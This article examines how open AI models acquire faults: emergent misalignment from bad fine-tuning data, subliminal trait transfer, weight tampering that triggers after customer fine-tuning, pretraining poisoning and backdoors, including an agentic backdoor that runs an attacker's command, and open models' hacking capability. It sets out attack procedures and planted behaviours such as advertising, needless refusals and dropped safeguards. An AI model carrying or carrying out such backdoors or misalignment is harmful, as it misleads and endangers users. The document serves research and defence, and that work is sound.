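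There is some evidence from real users' questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models trained on insecure code with 2,000 random prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A judge model rated the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100, and the average was 27.7. That is surprisingly high, but an average doesn't show how many answers would have hurt anyone, and the comparison includes no score for the unmodified models. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation 0.60).

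Users of a specialised product are unlikely to ask it random questions. If the clinic had trained its chatbot on bad medical advice, patients would mostly ask about medicine, and those answers would be bad even if the problem didn't spread to other subjects. Staff who used the same chatbot to draft letters might see the broader effect less often, and would have no reason to expect it.

### A persona or an easier solution

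Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, including an unpleasant character. That character's other habits then appear in unrelated answers.

To test this, the researchers broke GPT-4o's internal calculations down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. A feature linked to toxic characters became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

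Vetter and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with the four open models in the table. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the bad datasets had produced. This is modest evidence on its own, since strengthening a feature for villainous talk might make any model talk like a villain. Stronger evidence comes from the reverse test, in which weakening a single feature in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 cut their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. But weakening the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a single persona can't explain all of the misalignment.

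Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona account, arguing that a model with a new personality should behave badly everywhere. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that the fine-tuned model gave worse answers to closer questions. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that rewriting advice as code, without changing its content, made it much less effective at causing misalignment.

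Their figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best correlation in each model, and both choices make a correlation stronger. As a comparison, they told the original models to act evil and found almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But that average combines +0.69 for Gemma with −0.66 for OLMo. The fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.65, so in that model an evil persona and emergent misalignment followed the same pattern.

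Another explanation is that the general lesson is easier to learn. A model trained on bad financial advice can lower its loss by learning to give bad advice about money or by learning to give bad advice on any subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in 2026 that the general solution did better than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to push Qwen2.5-32B towards a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No run that learned the financial data equally well behaved clearly better elsewhere.

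This is weak support, because it covers one model and one dataset, and a learning schedule doesn't change which behaviour the data reward. The mixing experiment fits the explanation better. When Dubiński and colleagues added good answers on other subjects, the misbehaviour appeared only on prompts that looked like code. Those answers penalise a general change in behaviour, as the honest examples in *PoisonForge* did.

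The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made unpleasant character may be why the general solution is so easy to reach. Under either explanation, the original developer supplies a model in which good and bad behaviour on different subjects are already linked, so downstream training on bad behaviour in one subject can affect the others. Safety training doesn't create this link, since Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a version of Qwen that had received none.

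### How far good data reverse it

Retraining a misaligned model on good examples quickly reduces misaligned answers on the standard test. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and gave it 35 further training steps on secure code, with four examples in each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous reply. Retraining on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. Outside that test, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

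An open model seemed to recover even faster, but this was mostly due to a difference in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 sound examples, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The model had apparently learned to link its bad behaviour to short answers.

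Some misbehaviour can also remain after retraining without showing up in the standard test. Dubiński and colleagues retrained an insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations and found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the code template, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, which for a programming assistant would mean about 41 misaligned answers in every 10,000.

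Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early instead. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, training could have stopped before the misalignment appeared, with at least 90% of the new skill already learned. Betley and colleagues had concluded from one Qwen model that early stopping was not a simple fix, because the skill and the misalignment kept growing together. The later study covers more models, but the skill it preserves is writing insecure code, so a team that didn't know its data were bad would still end up with a programming assistant that put security flaws in its users' software.

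The clinic would do better to correct the data and train again from the original weights. If it can only retrain the damaged model, it should use good answers of the same length and format as the bad ones, and test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the bad data.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment were generated by AI models. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue 14,927 sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the results, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The copy gave misaligned answers, mainly to questions formatted like the training data. Someone reading the data closely might have spotted the cause, because numbers with bad associations, such as 666, appeared repeatedly.

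In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model to love, say, cats, and the model then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as an unaltered copy of the same model, is then fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses numbers from a model without the trait as a control, to rule out an effect of training on numbers in general.

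Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5 7B. More worrying traits can be transmitted the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein note this for misalignment, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports it for backdoors.

The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about small training steps, which in simplified form goes as follows. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is the change that gives the teacher its trait. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs on any prompt differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights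 by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, even if the prompts are only about numbers. If the student started from different weights, its J would also differ, and the argument would fail.

The argument guarantees only the direction of one small training step. It doesn't guarantee that a love of cats will survive thousands of larger steps. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but prompting a teacher leaves its weights the same. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding that accounts for prompted teachers. A system prompt acts much like a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, and the student learns to add a similar set.

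### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and found that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it was weak when the adapter's rank, the width of its two thin grids, was too small or too large. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves after a rank-32 adapter was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

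| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The preference was strong only when the student had the same named identity in training and testing. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. That is reassuring about deliberate attacks, because an attacker who plants such data usually can't choose the victim's adapter settings or prompt. But a team that trains an adapter and then launches it with the same system prompt creates the conditions that favour transmission by accident.

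### Training on a sibling's answers

Suppose the clinic likes the friendly tone of a medical chatbot that a stranger made from Qwen2.5 7B. It has the chatbot answer 10,000 patients' questions, asks its nurses to remove anything wrong, and fine-tunes its own copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the remaining answers. Both models come from the same released weights. If the stranger's model also had a bias towards one drug company, or a hidden fault, the clinic's model might pick it up from answers that never mention the company, and the nurses could not have found it by reading those answers more carefully.

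It is unclear how likely this is. The experiments mostly use teacher models with an exaggerated preference for something harmless, and a faint bias might not be passed on. But medical answers contain far more text than lists of numbers, which gives a trait more ways to pass to the student model.

Choosing a teacher model from another family helps, but may not be enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent between models with a common origin, not as exclusive to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different architectures. That study suggests that earlier attempts mostly failed partly because they used number sequences.

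The original release is probably the safest related model to learn from, since its answers can only pull the student towards its original behaviour. If the clinic wants the tone of the stranger's model, it can train one student on that model's answers and another on the original model's answers to the same questions, then compare the two under the system prompt it plans to use. The comparison should cover more than the traits the clinic suspects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested teachers with traits such as a favourite colour and found that a student sometimes moved further towards a related trait than towards its teacher's own. A clinic that checked only for one drug company's name could therefore miss a new preference for that company's competitor.

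## Faults already present in the downloaded model

When a chatbot starts misbehaving after fine-tuning, the fault may already have been in the downloaded weights, even though the team that fine-tuned it is the obvious suspect. The fine-tuning may only have brought the fault out. A redistributor can put such a fault in the weights on purpose, and so can a stranger who writes on web pages that the original developer trains on.

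### A model that misbehaves only after fine-tuning

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) prepared models that passed safety tests as downloaded but misbehaved once a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The fine-tuning itself triggers the behaviour, whereas a normal backdoor needs a trigger in a message. The attacker therefore doesn't need to do anything after publishing the model, or to know who downloads it or what data they use.

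The attacker produces a model that behaves well as published but often misbehaves after small changes to its weights, such as those from a customer's fine-tuning. While preparing the model, the attacker simulates this fine-tuning by repeatedly making a temporary copy, training it briefly on general-purpose instructions and measuring how strongly it shows the unwanted behaviour. After each round, the attacker adjusts the original model so that the next copy will show more of it. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers close to a clean model's before any fine-tuning. A third part applies random changes to the weights instead of fine-tuning, which helps the behaviour appear after kinds of training that the attacker didn't simulate.

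Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours on small models, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-2. The behaviours were naming a fast-food chain in unrelated answers, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless requests with flimsy excuses. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets. The figures in brackets are for clean models given the same training.

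| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0.0%) | 27.5% (0.0%) | 48.3% (0.0%) |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.6% (0.0%) | 47.2% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) |
| Answering harmful requests, Llama 1B | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
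| Answering harmful requests, Llama 3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama 1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | – |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so the comparison needs clean models. After training on programming data, the tampered 3B Llama answered 89.9% of harmful requests and the clean one answered 42.7%, so the tampering accounts for only about half of the tampered model's rate. After training on medical questions, the tampering accounts for most of the rate.

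The attack was least effective when the customer's training data conflicted with the planted behaviour. Training on general instructions, which teaches a model to answer plainly, triggered neither the advertising nor the needless refusals.

Two variations would make the attack harder to notice. In one, a Llama 1B fine-tuned on programming data named the chain in 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained a particular keyword, and in 0.1% when it didn't. In the other, Gloaguen and colleagues first made a 3B Llama better at Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. The tampered model scored 48% on a Galician test, compared with 42% for the ordinary one, which would give people a good reason to download it. After fine-tuning on medical questions, it advertised in 92.3% of its answers.

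### Settings that weakened the attack

A distributor can't control how customers fine-tune. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore varied the training settings for the advertising version of Llama 1B, running each setting five times. These are some of the average rates:

| Fine-tuning setting | Medical questions | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
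| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Adapter instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| A simpler update rule (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The table doesn't support Gloaguen and colleagues' description of this as strong robustness. The behaviour survived much longer training. In separate tests it also survived two other training methods, appearing in about 7% to 17% of answers. But raising or lowering the learning rate nearly removed it, as did training an adapter on programming data. A clinic that trained an adapter would have had a good chance of avoiding most of the effect.

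A medical chatbot that advertises in 8.8% of its answers is still a serious failure. An attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some customers to use settings that let the attack work. The tests covered one behaviour in the smallest model, so they don't show whether the attack on refusals, which started from much higher rates, is equally sensitive to settings.

Defenders can use the same fragility to check for tampering inexpensively. When Gloaguen and colleagues compressed the tampered Llama to 4 bits per weight, it advertised in 91.8% of its answers without any fine-tuning, compared with 0.4% at 8 bits. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. A team can test a compressed or noisy copy before paying for training, although an attacker who knew about these checks might be able to prepare a model that passes them.

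Ordinary capability tests might also help detect tampering. The advertising version of Phi-2 scored 66.5% on a set of science questions, down from 76.3%, and the 3B Llama with the hidden loss of refusals fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming test. Gloaguen and colleagues regard the tampered models as close to the originals on most tests. A user would probably miss drops like these without running the original model on the same tests.

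The researchers only had enough computing power for models with up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the larger models that most companies would choose.

### 250 documents

An attacker who tampers with a model's weights must control a file that people download, but one who poisons the original training data only needs the developer to collect the poisoned text. The poisoning fault then reaches everyone who uses the official release.

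Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text it takes to plant a fault in a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

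The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a model straight after its initial training, whereas most harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training. But it is easier to make a model produce gibberish than to make it ignore its safeguards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours or larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about nine times the size of the largest model in the study.

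Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a second experiment, they taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (fragments of text), so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest.

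| | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the share had to be 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed if the share had to be 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

An attacker needed only 250 poisoned documents for either corpus, but would have needed almost 22 times as many for the larger one if the poisoned share decided the outcome. The extra clean text therefore gave hardly any protection. A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

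The share does matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of a model's training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1, for example, the same amount of corrupted text in a corpus 20 times as large would do a twentieth of the damage. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text, which isn't true of one who plants a response to a rare phrase.

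Planting a more dangerous backdoor also seems to take more poisoned text than planting one that produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make models run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then turned the models into software agents using only clean data. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare trigger.

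When they cut the rare-trigger poison to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, the figure was 1.4%. Souly and colleagues had reliably made models produce gibberish with slightly less text. The comparison is rough, since the 1.4% comes from a single training run and the two teams measured success differently, but it fits Anthropic's caution about harmful behaviours.

The behaviour was rare straight after the initial training because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught them the format, and the command then appeared in 92.0% of the tests with the natural trigger. An investigator who compared the models before and after fine-tuning would have wrongly blamed the clean dataset.

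### From web comments to training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set. A real attacker would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely this is when the attacker posts comments on other people's websites, as propaganda campaigns already do.

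The team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in their saved copies of the pages and never posted anything on a live site. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the training data for the OLMo family of open models.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
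| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 random pages, most of them without a comment section. The attacker could do this with automated commenting. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

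The estimate could be too high, because some sites block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, or too low, because an attacker could choose pages likely to pass the filters. Other developers also filter differently. Some have an AI model rewrite web text before training, and in a simulation this removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. Such a developer might therefore remove the gibberish documents used in the 250-document study but let well-written misinformation through.

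Later training can also weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction training on clean conversations reduced this gap from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, but in the smallest model the gap only fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

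So the effect faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with size. The first team planted a mild preference and Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger, but neither team tested why the trends differ. The form of the planted text may partly explain it. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the same backdoor succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in one form and 92.7% in another.

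Developers could reduce the risk by removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. They could be more cautious with pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare saved copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. Website owners can help by requiring a login and limiting how often anyone can post.

### False medical facts

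Unlike backdoors, false facts affect everyone who asks about the subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a Nature Medicine study in which Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, the dataset on which EleutherAI trained GPT-J.

TechSpot reports that the team picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing falsehoods about them. Replacing 0.5% or 1% of the text on the chosen topics with these falsehoods made the models worse on those topics and on other medical questions. When the falsehoods made up only 0.001% of all the training data, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information. That figure includes mistakes that clean models would also make, but NYU Langone, the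 hospital group behind the research, describes the rise in the risk of medical harm as significant.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than 100 dollars in total to generate. This assumes that poisoned text must still make up 0.001% of the training data, or 20 million tokens. The 250-document result suggests that far fewer articles might be enough, but it may not apply here. The training data also contains thousands of accurate pages about any common drug, so the share of poisoned text could matter more for a false claim about that drug than for a trigger that appears nowhere else.

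The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a clinic choosing a model by its test scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Better prompts and further training on instructions did not fix the models.

The team had more success checking the answers. Their software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationship, such as a drug treating a disease, in a knowledge graph, a database of verified links between medical concepts. If the graph doesn't support the claim, the software flags the answer. NYU Langone gives its sensitivity as 91.9%. At that rate, if 70 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers were harmful, the software would catch about 64 and miss about 6. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many of the other 930 answers the software would flag by mistake, and a clinic would need that figure before relying on the software. The graph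 could also lack a new treatment, and the software could miss advice that is dangerous because of what the advice leaves out.

This kind of screening works regardless of where a falsehood came from, so it helps patients but doesn't identify the cause. Much of the misinformation on the web predates attempts to poison models, and even medical journals contain outdated treatments.

### Finding out where a fault began

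Suppose the clinic downloads a repackaged model and fine-tunes it on its nurses' answers, and the chatbot then keeps recommending one brand of tablet. The clinic can repeat the fine-tuning on a copy obtained directly from the original developer. It can also fine-tune the suspect download on unrelated clean data. A control, the developer's copy fine-tuned on the clean data, makes four versions to compare. The table shows whether the fault should appear in each.

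| Version | Distributor tampered with the download | Fault in the original release | Bad fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download, clinic's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's copy, clinic's data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download, unrelated data | Usually | Usually | No |
| Developer's copy, unrelated data | No | Usually | No |

Gloaguen and colleagues' results for the 3B Llama illustrate the first pattern. After training on medical questions, the tampered copy answered 92.1% of harmful requests and the clean copy 22.5%. After training on mathematics, the figures were 94.7% and 24.2%. The choice of copy changed the rate by about 70 points and the choice of training data by less than 3, so the fault was in the tampered copy.

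Before training anything, the clinic should compare its files with the developer's. If the full-precision weights are identical, no distributor has altered them, so any fault must come from the original release or the clinic's own changes. Compression itself changes the weights, so this check can't show whether a distributor also altered a compressed file in other ways.

### When the comparison misleads

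The test's result depends on which unrelated data is used. The tampered Llama 1B advertised in 48.3% of its answers after training on medical questions but in only 0.1% after training on general instructions. If the clinic had used general instructions for its comparison, it would have seen almost no advertising and wrongly blamed the nurses' answers. Using several very different datasets makes this mistake less likely.

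The training settings have to match too. An investigator who used an adapter for the comparison to save money could remove most of the effect and wrongly conclude that the downloaded model was not at fault. If the model has a backdoor, all four versions will look clean unless the test includes the trigger. The clinic should therefore test with the exact messages from its logs that produced the bad answers, along with the system prompt in use at the time.

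The source of lost refusals is harder to trace than the source of a brand name. Ordinary fine-tuning on many kinds of data can weaken refusals in any copy of a model, and a fault in the original release would be expected to produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator has to fine-tune the model several times and compare how much its refusals weaken with how much those of similar models weaken after the same training.

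If the developer's own release seems to be at fault, the clinic can next repeat the fine-tuning on another developer's model, but both models may have learned from the same poisoned source. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used training collections. If both models learned a false claim about a drug from the same web pages, both would repeat it, and the clinic might wrongly blame its own data. Checking the claim against a medical reference would at least show that it is false, and searching the nurses' answers for it would show whether the clinic had taught it to the model.

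Sometimes there is no clean copy to compare a model with. Nobody else publishes a version of the tampered Galician model, and its weights should differ from the ordinary Llama's even without tampering. A user could train that Llama on public Galician data and compare the two models after the same fine-tuning, but some differences would come from the training recipe rather than the tampering. The user's best protection would then be to test the finished model on subjects well outside its job, where an advertisement for a fast-food chain would be easy to spot.

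## What the base model contributes: gpt-oss and GLM-5.3

An open model with no hidden faults can still be the source of most of the danger in what people later make from it, because removing its refusals exposes whatever knowledge it already contains. Adding more knowledge takes expertise, data and computing power. Before release, a developer can attack its own model and test the result to try to measure what knowledge the model contains and what others could add.

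### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on 5 August 2025, describes how Eric Wallace and four colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call the method malicious fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals with ten examples, which made it more willing to help but taught it almost nothing. Wallace's team tried to make gpt-oss more skilled as well as more willing.

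For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model could browse the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, the team trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

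The team then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open and closed models on tests of severe risks. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability in both subjects. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models that reach that level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

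A model somewhat weaker than o3 could still do more harm if nobody can monitor its use, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and cut them off. The argument from the o3 comparison therefore depends on whether OpenAI set the "High" threshold in the right place. The comparison with other open models is stronger on this point, because criminals could already download those. But every developer can make the same argument by comparing a new model with the previous release. If each of ten releases raised capability by a "marginal" 3%, the last would be about 34% more capable than the model before the first.

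A test like this is most informative when it separates the ability a model already had from the ability an attacker added. Suppose the original model completes 2 of 100 attack exercises because it refuses most of them, a copy with its refusals removed completes 20, and a copy that is also trained in hacking completes 26. Of the 24 extra successes, 18 come from ability the model already had and 6 from the new training. The original developer would be responsible for most of the final model's skill, even though someone else made it dangerous.

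The results also reflect only the training methods and data available in 2025. OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would attack gpt-oss that year, but the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods and data. In a few years, someone may produce a more harmful version of the model than the worst case from August 2025.

### How far open models trail closed ones

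The models OpenAI used for comparison soon fell behind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first analysis of the gap between open and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

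They matched each open model with the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between the two releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking an encryption scheme. The easiest require some technical background, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The testers also had models attack simulated networks from start to finish. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. The testers estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it.

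| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Company network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, but not DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the company network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

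UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. The networks also had no defenders looking for intruders, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But the testers made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so they probably underestimated these models slightly.

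Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support the shorter estimate for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Refusals hardly slowed the British testers. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were also cheaper to run than the Opus models they were paired with. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 45 with V4-Pro.

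UK AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. But its estimate could not show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose jumps in hacking ability were among the largest the institute had seen.

### GLM-5.3

An open model came close within about five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By early September anyone could download the model.

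In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in tests they ran for Anthropic. Mythos Preview can build complete attacks on its own, and Anthropic had released it only to a limited group of trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software.

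One test asked the models to write a complete exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, for known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Another asked them to take full control of open-source programs. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known browser bugs | – | 50 of 410 (12.2%) | 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
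| Full control of open-source programs | 0% | 4% | 6% |

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance. Anthropic takes GLM-5.3's 4%, after GLM-5.2's zero, as a sign that open models have crossed a threshold. The comparison between the two GLM models is weak evidence on its own, because the test had only 100 tasks. If the models were equally good and their results differed on just four tasks, GLM-5.3 would do better on all four by chance one time in 16. But GLM-5.3 also improved in Z.ai's own tests, where it more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, the test with the browser bugs, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

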